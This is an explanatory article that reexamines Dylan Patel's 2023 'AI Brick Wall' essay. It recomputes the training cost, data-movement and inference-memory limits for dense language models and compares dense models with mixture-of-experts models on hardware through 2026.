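# SemiAnalysis's "The AI Brick Wall" (2023): the limits it set for dense language models, and what became of them

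## What the essay argued: the cost of training a dense model

*The AI Brick Wall* is an essay by Dylan Patel about how far language models can grow. He published it on 24 January 2023 in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter and research firm that covers computer chips and the AI industry. The full title calls the wall "a practical limit for scaling dense transformer models" and adds that GPT-4, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, would break past it. About the first third of the essay is free to read. The rest, for subscribers, covers ways to train models more efficiently and run them more cheaply, including some that Patel expected OpenAI to use in GPT-4.

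In the free part of the essay, Patel argues that the cost of training creates the wall. His argument there does not involve memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, although readers often remember the essay as an argument about memory. SemiAnalysis first made the memory argument in July 2023, in an article on GPT-4 that described the January essay as a discussion of the wall "from a training cost standpoint".

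### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The main alternative is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of many interchangeable blocks.

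Engineers measure the work of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A simple rule gives the total for a dense model. Each parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes twice as much arithmetic again. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

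training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule doesn't specify how many tokens a model of a given size should be trained on. To find out, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and looked for the split between size and data that gave the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of compute (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They found that size and data should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher. A model trained at roughly 20 tokens per parameter is called Chinchilla-optimal.

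Patel's limit applies to dense models, and the ratio of training tokens to parameters makes it severe. If tokens must rise in proportion to parameters, compute rises with the square of the parameter count, N (6 × N × 20N, or 120N²). A model ten times larger has ten times as many parameters to update and is trained on ten times as much text, so it needs a hundred times the compute.

### Rebuilding the figures

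A Chinchilla-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs 20 trillion training tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues give nearly the same projection, 1.27 × 10²⁶. The most advanced publicly described dense model when Patel wrote was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists its training compute as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The trillion-parameter model would be nearly twice PaLM's size but would need almost fifty times its compute, mostly because Google had trained PaLM on far less text than the Chinchilla ratio recommended.

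Patel used a chip's speed, a utilization rate and a rental price to convert FLOP into dollars. The chip was Nvidia's A100, which peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. Utilization is the share of that peak that a real job achieves, and Patel put the ceiling for large language models at about 60%. The price, $1.50 per chip per hour, came from a SemiAnalysis survey of startups and larger companies renting clusters of 256 chips. The essay does not show the calculation, but it is easy to redo.

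| | 1 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at 20 per parameter | 20 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| A100 hours at 60% to 50% utilization | 178 to 214 million | 18 to 21 billion |
| Cost at $1.50 an hour | $270 to $320 million | $27 to $32 billion |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 74 to 89 days | 20 to 24 years |
| Time on 1 million chips | 7 to 9 days | 2.0 to 2.4 years |

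Patel estimated that training the smaller model would cost about $300 million and take three months on 100,000 chips, and that the larger would cost about $30 billion and take over two years on a million chips. The method supports these figures. At 45% utilization, it also gives a cost of $1.75 million for training a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, exactly Patel's estimate of the optimal cost. The startup MosaicML was then selling such a training run for about $2.5 million, including its software tools.

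If anything the estimate is slightly low, though not by enough to change the order of magnitude. Google reached 57.8% utilization on PaLM counting everything the chips did, but 46.2% counting only the arithmetic the model required. The difference is work that the chips repeat to save memory. Patel's FLOP totals leave out this repeated work, so they should be divided by the lower rate, which raises the cost of a trillion-parameter model to about $350 million. Patel pointed out that the estimate also excludes staff, data collection and recovery from failures.

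Patel also wrote that the servers and networking alone for the larger model would use more power than a nuclear reactor generates. Nvidia rates its eight-chip A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts, so the 125,000 servers needed to hold a million chips would draw up to about 0.8 gigawatts. That is somewhat less than the one gigawatt a typical large reactor produces, though networking would narrow the gap. The claim is plainly true of a cluster that could finish training in three months, which would need eight to ten million chips and draw about 7 or 8 gigawatts.

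Patel wrote that the servers for that three-month run would cost "hundreds of billions of dollars". Nvidia launched the eight-chip server at $199,000, so a million or more of them would cost $200 to $240 billion before networking, which is just enough to support his claim.

### Where the arithmetic stops

The costs follow from the price, the utilization rate and the 20-to-1 ratio, but the location of the wall is a judgement. Patel considered the trillion-parameter run feasible for the largest technology companies because they could afford a few billion dollars of hardware. He dismissed the run with ten times as many parameters, writing, "This is not practical." The limit therefore lies somewhere between these two runs, which differ tenfold in parameters and a hundredfold in cost. Its position depends on how much a company will pay for one model and how long it will wait, which can't be determined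 from calculations about chips.

The limit also depends on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. At Patel's prices, a developer could train a trillion-parameter dense model on 300 billion tokens, the number used to train GPT-3, for under $5 million, but a smaller model trained on more text would do better for the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a trillion parameters is unlikely to be the best size for a training budget below about 10²⁶ FLOP. However, their largest experimental model had 16 billion parameters, so their figures for one and ten trillion are long extrapolations, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets. Patel acknowledged the criticism of their wide error bars but thought the direction of the finding was right.

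Patel limited the band to "today's hardware" and wrote that new hardware was coming, along with methods that would cut the cost of training. He did not make the much stronger prediction that no one would ever train a larger dense model.

Cost aside, Patel thought models probably could not reach ten trillion parameters "given current error rates and quantization estimates". Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. In the free part of the essay, Patel does not explain how quantization would limit a model's size or which errors the remark refers to. If Patel meant hardware failures, later experience suggests that they interrupt training but don't prevent it. While training Llama 3.1, discussed below, Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' memory, but still completed the run.

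### Llama 3.1 and other large dense models

The best-documented large dense model since the essay is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the six-operations rule. The run used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the successor to the A100, at 38% to 43% utilization, well below the 50% to 60% that Patel assumed in his $300 million estimate. At 40%, training a trillion-parameter model on A100s would have cost $400 million.

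Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability", as part of a wider policy of keeping the project simple. It did not give cost as the reason, and cost did not force the choice at this size. Training took less than a third of the compute that Patel's trillion-parameter model needs, and Meta picked the size to suit its compute budget. Its researchers ran their own version of the DeepMind experiments and projected that the best model for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. If this ratio also holds for larger models, a trillion-parameter dense model needs twice the compute that Patel assumed, and dense models would reach the wall at a smaller size than the essay estimated.

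In 2024 researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom released Tele-FLM-1T, a dense model with a trillion parameters, which they had grown in stages from a model of 52 billion. They trained it on a small fraction of the 20 trillion tokens it would need under the Chinchilla ratio, so it is one of the cheap, undertrained models that Patel's limit did not cover. There seems to be no public account of a dense model of that size trained on the full 20 trillion. This is only moderate evidence that none exists, since the leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing the sizes of their models.

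Developers who expect heavy use also have a reason other than the cost of training to stay below a trillion dense parameters, even when they can afford more. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so they can save money overall by training a small model on many more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens for each.

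### Training budgets since 2023

Compute budgets have passed the lower end of Patel's band. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In September 2026 it listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is four times the requirement for a trillion-parameter dense model. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) relays a newer New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about eight times the requirement.

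These compute totals do not show whether a model is dense, and they may include later stages of training that Patel's calculation did not cover. But they do show that developers now routinely use at least as much compute as it would take to train a Chinchilla-optimal dense model of a trillion parameters.

The upper limit of ten trillion parameters has held so far. Training a dense model of that size would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, twelve times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap would close in about eighteen months. At the same rate, compute would grow from the amount needed for one trillion parameters to the amount needed for ten trillion in less than three years.

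Clusters have grown to match. Epoch AI estimates that a data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and a capital cost of $35 billion. That single site has a reactor's worth of power, which Patel had cited as a sign of impracticality. At Meta's 40% utilization, a site of that size could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five days and complete the ten-trillion-parameter run in a little over sixteen months. If the owners wrote off the building and chips over five years, that run would account for about $10 billion in depreciation, a third of Patel's price, before electricity. New Carlisle is no longer the largest site. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first.

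Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital expenditures of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, and they spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's total at nearly three times that of 2024. The four companies now spend roughly as much in one quarter as the servers for Patel's three-month run would have cost. But that money pays for many data centers and for serving customers, and no company is known to have committed close to that much to one model.

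Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Patel's $300 million would have taken most of the company's 2023 compute budget, but it equals only about three days of its current spending. The $30 billion run, at the A100 prices of 2023, would equal nine months of current spending. That would still be a reckless amount to bet on one model, but it is no longer an absurd sum.

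Training text may be harder to obtain. Patel left data for a later article, but at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten trillion parameters needs 200 trillion tokens, about thirteen times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, before adjusting for quality. Including images, video and repeated passes over the same material, it estimates a supply equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Even the low end would be enough for Patel's larger model, although much of that supply would not be new, good-quality text.

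### Moving data between chips

Patel's calculation assumes that ten times as many chips do ten times as much useful work. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) examines when that stops being true. It fixes training runs at three months, ignores cost, and models how much time the chips would spend moving data instead of calculating. In its model, utilization on 2024 hardware begins to fall noticeably for runs beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's companion article, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, puts the point at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 15 trillion parameters for a Chinchilla-optimal dense model.

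Training becomes less efficient when the work is split into small pieces. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two d-by-d grids takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² memory reads and writes, so with large grids the arithmetic takes most of the time and the chips stay busy. A larger run on a fixed deadline needs more chips, and each gets a smaller piece. As d shrinks, the arithmetic falls faster than the memory traffic, until the chips sit idle waiting for data. The chips must also exchange results, and these exchanges increase as the cluster grows.

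Further out lies a limit that extra chips cannot move at all. Training proceeds in steps: the model processes a batch of B tokens, adjusts its parameters and only then starts on the next batch. A Chinchilla-optimal model with N parameters needs 20N / B such steps, so a run of length t leaves each step at most tB / 20N. Within a step the chips must exchange results about four times for every layer of the network, and each exchange takes at least some minimum time, the latency. With L layers and a latency of τ, the run can finish on time only if

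N ≤ tB / (80 × L × τ)

Epoch AI calculates that a three-month training run, with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, could train a model of at most about 400 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It calls this limit the latency wall. Larger batches or fewer layers would raise it. When Epoch AI assumed that batch size grows faster, at a rate another team had measured in 2024, the point where utilization starts to fall rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. It is uncertain how far developers can enlarge batches before the extra tokens stop helping.

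The top of Patel's band, 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is almost exactly where, by these estimates, utilization starts to fall. The agreement is a coincidence, since Patel reasoned from prices and Epoch AI's researchers from physical delays, but it means the essay's assumption of steady utilization was fair across nearly the whole range it covered. A chip that does more arithmetic per dollar lowers every cost Patel calculated, but it raises the data-movement limit only if its memory and connections also improve. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 reaches that limit at a smaller scale than the A100 does.

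## The memory limit on running a large model

Within six months of the essay, SemiAnalysis had changed its view of the main limit. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) called training costs "irrelevant" and wrote that "the real AI brick wall, is inference", which means running a finished model to produce text. They expected several companies to build training supercomputers worth over $100 billion, close to the sums that Patel had treated as prohibitive in January. A company pays to train a model once but pays for inference with every answer, and Patel and Wong put the total cost of inference at several times the cost of training.

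The new argument concerns speed as well as cost. Patel and Wong claimed that the best server of 2023 could not run a dense trillion-parameter model fast enough to keep up with a quick reader, because it could not read the parameters from memory in time.

### Why generating text strains memory

A language model processes the user's whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic usually limits the first stage and memory limits the second.

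The parameters of a large model do not fit on the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. They sit in stacks of memory beside it, and to produce one token the chip must fetch every parameter of a dense model. Memory capacity is the number of bytes those stacks hold. Memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, and the size of the model together cap the speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (parameters × bytes per parameter)

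The chip must also read the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens in the conversation, which grows with the conversation. For one user, the cache is small compared with the parameters. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that the cache for a 64,000-token conversation with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 15.75 GB, about 4% of the space the parameters need.

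Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, measured how much working one token at a time slows a model. On an ordinary server processor, they ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that generates text token by token, and BERT-Base, a Google model of nearly the same dimensions that processes all its tokens together. The two needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it made far more memory reads.

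### The July calculation

Patel and Wong based their speed targets on how fast people read, which is about 250 words per minute for an average person and about 1,000 for the fastest. They converted these speeds to 8.33 and 33.33 tokens per second, which assumes two tokens per word. That is too many for ordinary English. *On Device AI* (Patel and Wisdom, 2023), an earlier SemiAnalysis article that applied the same targets to phones and laptops, equates a token with about four characters. An English word with its space averages five or six characters, so the targets should be nearer 5 to 6 tokens per second for an average reader and 21 to 25 for the fastest.

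The server holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia lists each at 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, or 640 GB and 26.8 TB/s for the server. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, a trillion parameters take up 2 TB, so the server could read them at most 13.4 times per second. Patel and Wong assumed that the KV cache, intermediate results and hardware inefficiency would together take up as much bandwidth as reading the parameters. This assumption halves every speed, and they thought the true overhead was larger.

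| Bits per parameter | Size of a trillion parameters | Fits in 640 GB? | Tokens per second, at most | With the overhead allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | No | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 1 TB | No | 26.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | Yes | 53.6 | 26.8 |

SemiAnalysis's claim that eight H100s cannot serve such a model at 33.33 tokens per second holds at all three precisions if the overhead is included. Without the overhead, it fails at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the server has enough bandwidth to meet the lower target, the speed of an average reader, even with the overhead. But the model does not fit in the server's memory at 16 or 8 bits, so capacity rules it out at those precisions regardless of bandwidth.

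Patel and Wong put the practical ceiling for this server at about 300 billion "feed-forward" parameters, meaning those in the blocks that hold most of a model's parameters. Their text does not give the precision or speed behind the figure. With 16-bit parameters, the overhead allowance and 20 tokens per second, a speed they mention in the same passage, the formula gives 335 billion. At 33.33 tokens per second, it gives only 200 billion. With Nvidia's rounded bandwidth figure of 3 TB/s and 20 tokens per second, it gives exactly 300 billion.

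Memory capacity alone gives almost the same limit, since 640 GB holds 320 billion 16-bit parameters. The two limits are close because an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so a model that fills the memory can produce at most 42 tokens per second, or 21 with the overhead, at any precision.

### Spreading the model over more chips

Capacity is the easier limit to overcome. An operator can fit the 2 TB model on four H100 servers by putting a consecutive quarter of its layers on each. But each token must pass through the four servers in turn, so the total reading time is the same as for one server with a bigger memory, and the ceiling of 13.4 tokens per second still applies.

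To go faster, the operator must split each layer across more chips, which all read their shares at once. As in training, the chips must then exchange results several times per layer, so they need fast links. Engineers call a group of chips with such links a scale-up domain. In the H100 servers in the July article, each domain had eight chips.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the trade-off. For a model with N parameters of p bytes each, on G chips with bandwidth W each,

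time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√G − 1) + p × N / (G × W)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and h the delay each time data hops between chips. The second term is the time spent reading parameters, which falls as chips are added. The first is the time spent waiting for exchanges, which rises. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower.

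Assuming 120 layers and Erdil's values of four exchanges and one microsecond per hop, a 16-bit dense model with a trillion parameters runs fastest on about 116 H100s, at 69 tokens per second. This is a best case, since the formula assumes unlimited network bandwidth and leaves out the July article's overhead. Even so, it suggests that the 300-billion-parameter ceiling came from the eight-chip server rather than the H100. Erdil also finds that the fastest arrangement costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

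Google had already run a model larger than that, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Patel and Wisdom describe it running on 64 of Google's own chips at 6.67 tokens per second, slightly below the July article's lower target.

### Serving many users at once

A server that generates text for one person leaves nearly all its computing capacity unused. Running a trillion-parameter dense model at 20 tokens per second takes 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 0.5% of what eight H100s can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Patel and Wong put the figure at under 5%, which is a correct but loose upper bound.

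Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching. In each step, the machine fetches each parameter once and applies it to many users' conversations, adding one token to each conversation. The number of conversations is the batch size.

Reiner Pope (2026), in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, sets out the consequences in two terms. Pope runs the chip startup MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips. The time for one step is at least the larger of the compute time and the memory time. Counting two operations per parameter, they are

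compute time = 2 × B × N_active / C

memory time = (p × N_total + B × S × k) / W

Here B is the batch size, C is the machine's arithmetic speed, and W is its total memory bandwidth. N_total is the number of parameters in the model, and N_active is the number used for each token. The two are equal in a dense model. S is the length of each conversation in tokens, and k is the number of bytes of KV cache per token.

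In a small batch, reading the parameters takes longer than the arithmetic. To find where the two balance, Pope leaves out the KV cache and sets the remaining times equal:

B = (p × C / 2W) × (N_total / N_active)

The first bracket depends on the chip and the number format. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers it is 2 × 989 / (2 × 3.35), or 295, and Pope gives about 300 as typical. The second bracket is the sparsity factor, which is total parameters divided by active parameters. A dense model of any size has a factor of 1 and breaks even at about 300 conversations. A mixture of experts needs a larger batch because many users together use all the experts. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 700 billion parameters for each token, so it has a factor of 19 and would break even at about 5,700. Pope uses a factor of 8 for DeepSeek, based on the share of experts in use, which gives about 2,400.

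Below the break-even point, adding users costs almost nothing because their tokens share a memory read that the machine has to make anyway. Pope estimates that serving people one at a time can cost a thousand times as much per token. Above that point, the cost depends mainly on arithmetic, so a larger batch saves little. Users barely notice the wait for a place in a batch, since a typical machine starts a new step about every 20 milliseconds.

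Batching does not reduce the minimum time per token. However many users share the step, the machine must still read all the parameters before anyone gets the next token, and reading them takes p × N_total / W. The July article's speed limit therefore applies at any batch size, but its argument about cost depends on how many users the operator has. A popular service can easily have 300 simultaneous conversations, but someone running a private copy usually can't.

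The KV cache limits the savings, because each conversation has its own cache and the machine must read all of them. Davies and colleagues modeled the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 128 chips with as many users as would fit in memory. The modeled system produced a total of 337,000 tokens per second with 4,000-token conversations, but only 16,000 with 128,000-token conversations.

### The same calculation on newer machines

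Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, widened the scale-up domain from eight chips to 72. Nvidia lists its GB200 NVL72 rack at 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth. That is 21 times the bandwidth of the H100 server, because the rack has nine times as many chips and each has 2.4 times the bandwidth. Nvidia's latest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and has 20.7 TB of memory and 1,400 TB/s of bandwidth.

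The table applies the July article's overhead allowance to all three machines.

| | 8 H100s | 72 Blackwell chips | 72 Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter dense model at 16 bits, tokens per second | 6.7, but does not fit | 144 | 350 |
| The same at 8 bits | 13.4, but does not fit | 288 | 700 |
| The same at 4 bits | 26.8 | 576 | 1,400 |
| Largest dense model at 33.33 tokens per second, 16 bits | 0.2 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
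| The same at 4 bits | 0.8 trillion | 17 trillion | 41 trillion |

These speeds are upper limits set by memory, and communication between chips lowers them. By Erdil's formula, communication would take about 7 milliseconds per token on 72 chips, which would cut the 16-bit speed on the Blackwell rack from 144 to about 71 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues assume much faster communication, at about half a millisecond per token for a model with 120 layers. Under either estimate, a model that Patel and Wong said could not keep up with a fast reader now far exceeds that reader's speed.

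The 4-bit rows also assume that the model still works well with such coarse numbers. Gholami and colleagues report that current methods can reduce parameters to 4 bits for inference with minimal loss of accuracy. Patel and Wisdom, however, warned that such compression affects a model's accuracy.

Under the assumptions that reproduce the 300-billion-parameter ceiling (16 bits per parameter, overhead and 20 tokens per second), the Blackwell rack could run a dense model of 6.7 trillion parameters, which would fill its memory. In 2023, inference speed limited dense models to sizes well below the January essay's range of 1 to 10 trillion parameters. On current racks, that limit falls within or above the range, so training cost may again be the tighter limit for a dense model.

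Cost per token has fallen too, but only for operators with enough users. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, Pope's illustrative price, the Blackwell rack costs 4 cents per second. One person using a trillion-parameter dense model at 8 bits could receive up to 576 tokens per second before overhead, at $69 per million tokens. If 312 people use it at once, the break-even batch for this rack, the cost falls to about 22 cents per million tokens.

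That price assumes short conversations. If each user had a 64,000-token conversation with a KV cache the size of Llama's, the machine would have to read 4.9 TB of cache at every step, as well as 1 TB of parameters. The step would take about 10 milliseconds instead of 1.7, and the cost would rise to $1.30 per million tokens. In long conversations, most of the data the machine has to read is now cache rather than parameters.

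Batching cannot reduce the cost of running a model below the cost of its arithmetic. A dense model with ten trillion parameters does ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with a trillion, so it costs at least ten times as much to run on the same hardware, even if the rack can read its weights quickly enough.

### Whether memory is falling further behind

Gholami and colleagues found that, every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of server chips had tripled, while memory bandwidth had grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold. They concluded that memory would soon be the main limit on serving large models, though they noted that inference with large batches may be an exception.

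Pope, by contrast, describes the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth as "reasonably stable" from the A100 to Blackwell. The specifications only partly support this. The ratio, which is the chip's part of the break-even formula, was about 155 for the 80 GB A100, with its roughly 2 TB/s of bandwidth. It rose to 295 for the H100, 312 for the first Blackwell rack, and 456 for Rubin with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's upgraded Blackwell rack, the GB300 NVL72, reaches 469 at 4 bits because it gained arithmetic speed but no bandwidth. The ratio was nearly flat from the H100 to the first Blackwell rack, but it has roughly tripled in the six years since the A100. At the rates Gholami and colleagues measured, it would have risen more than sixfold in that time.

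Number formats probably explain part of the difference. A chip typically does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which widens the gap between operations per second and bytes read per second. But each parameter also takes half as many bytes to read, so the break-even batch does not change. Ma and Patterson compare chips using a fixed format, and report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. By that measure the gap still grows, but by about 1.4-fold every two years, compared with 1.9-fold in the figures of Gholami and colleagues.

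As the ratio rises, an operator needs more simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy. The rise does not lower the speed limit for a single user, which depends only on bandwidth and the size of the model. Ma and Patterson report that the stacked memory used in AI chips also became about 35% more expensive, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, between 2023 and 2025. One remedy they propose is to stack flash memory in the same way, which could hold ten times as much. Flash wears out with repeated writing, but it could store a model's parameters, which do not change during inference.

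Developers have used up much of the added memory. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, observe that each increase in memory soon leads to larger models, longer conversations and bigger KV caches, until memory is again the constraint. By their account, the memory limit of July 2023 returns with each generation of hardware, at a larger model size.

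## Mixture of experts: what it saves and what it costs

The training and memory limits both exist because a dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) can have a trillion parameters and use only a few tens of billions for each token, which reduces the arithmetic in both training and use. But all the parameters must still be in memory, and a busy server still has to read nearly all of them at every step.

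### One token's path through a layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main blocks each. The attention block draws on earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, most or all layers have many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router picks which experts process each token.

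A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a grid of trained numbers to get a score for each expert, and the K experts with the highest scores process the token. The others do nothing. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

y = w₁ × f₁(x) + … + w_K × f_K(x)

where f₁ to f_K are the chosen experts and the weights are their scores, rescaled to add up to 1. The layer adds y to x and passes the result on, and the next layer's router makes a fresh choice. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use this form for the models they train at Amazon. They also copy a feature of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available parameters: one shared expert that processes every token alongside the chosen ones.

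If a router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the rest learn little, and the chips holding the overused experts delay the other chips. Some developers penalize uneven use during training. DeepSeek's method instead adds a small bonus to the scores of underused experts. The bonus affects which experts are chosen but not the weights used to sum their outputs.

Mixture of experts was already public when Patel wrote the January essay. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues used it to build a language model with 137 billion parameters, based on an older design than the transformer. GShard applied it to transformers in 2020, and the Switch Transformer then simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert.

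### Arithmetic, memory traffic and memory capacity

The six-operations rule for training compute still holds for a mixture of experts if only the active parameters are counted. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). That comes to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of what the January essay's trillion-parameter dense model needs. At Patel's prices and utilization, the run would cost about $7.5 million, compared with $300 million for the dense model.

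The real saving is smaller, because sparse models use chips less efficiently. Sarkar and colleagues predict that the best design they found for a cluster of 256 Nvidia B200 chips would reach only 12% utilization, compared with about 40% for Meta's dense Llama 3.1. At 12% utilization and Patel's prices, the Kimi K2 run would cost about $32 million, still roughly a tenth of the dense model's cost.

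The arithmetic needed to run the model falls in the same proportion. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, which comes to 64 billion operations for Kimi K2, compared with 2 trillion for a dense model of the same size.

Memory traffic is different, because it depends on how many tokens the machine processes together. For one user, the machine reads only the experts that one token needs. Other users' tokens need other experts. If a layer has E experts, each token uses K of them, and the choices are random, then a batch of B tokens touches on average this share of the experts:

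1 − (1 − K/E)^B

With 16 experts and 2 chosen per token, one token uses 12.5% of the experts, 8 tokens use about 66%, and 32 tokens use about 99%. Layers with more experts need more tokens to reach the same share. Kimi K3, a larger Moonshot model from July 2026, uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so 32 tokens would use only 44% of them, and it would take about 256 to reach 99%. This formula assumes random choices, but real choices are not random, and users with similar requests probably share experts more often. But a popular service runs batches of hundreds or thousands of tokens, large enough to use nearly every expert in either model.

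This is why the formula for step time in the previous section includes the time to read all the parameters. With a full batch, memory limits a sparse trillion-parameter model to the same speed per user as a dense one, which is the 53.6 tokens per second calculated earlier for 4-bit parameters on eight H100s. If Kimi K2 served a single user on that server, it would read only 16 GB per token, and memory alone would allow over 1,600 tokens per second, but that user would have to pay for the whole server.

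Sparsity saves no memory capacity. The router might send any token to any expert, so the operator must keep every expert loaded. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, which is still too much for two H100 servers.

### How much quality the extra parameters buy

A trillion sparse parameters are worth much less than a trillion dense ones. In his 2026 lecture, Pope cites a chart from *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark et al., 2022), in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters matches a dense model of 1.3 billion. Increasing the number of experts 64-fold therefore gave the same improvement as increasing active parameters about 3.5-fold. Pope calls this a huge increase in parameters for a modest gain in efficiency, but still thinks it worthwhile for an operator with enough users to share each read of the parameters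 from memory.

Clark and colleagues also concluded that sparse models lose their advantage above a certain size. But they had trained all their models on the same amount of text, and later work points to that as the reason. Ludziejewski and colleagues varied both the amount of text and the number of experts, training over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. In their results, the saving in training compute grows with model size, provided that the training text grows too. Their formula also calls for more text for sparse models at the same compute. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, it recommends 89 billion tokens for a dense model with 18.8 billion parameters, and 137 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts and 12.2 billion active parameters.

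Tiny models show the same dependence on data. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models when trained on 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla ratio, but better when trained on 4 billion.

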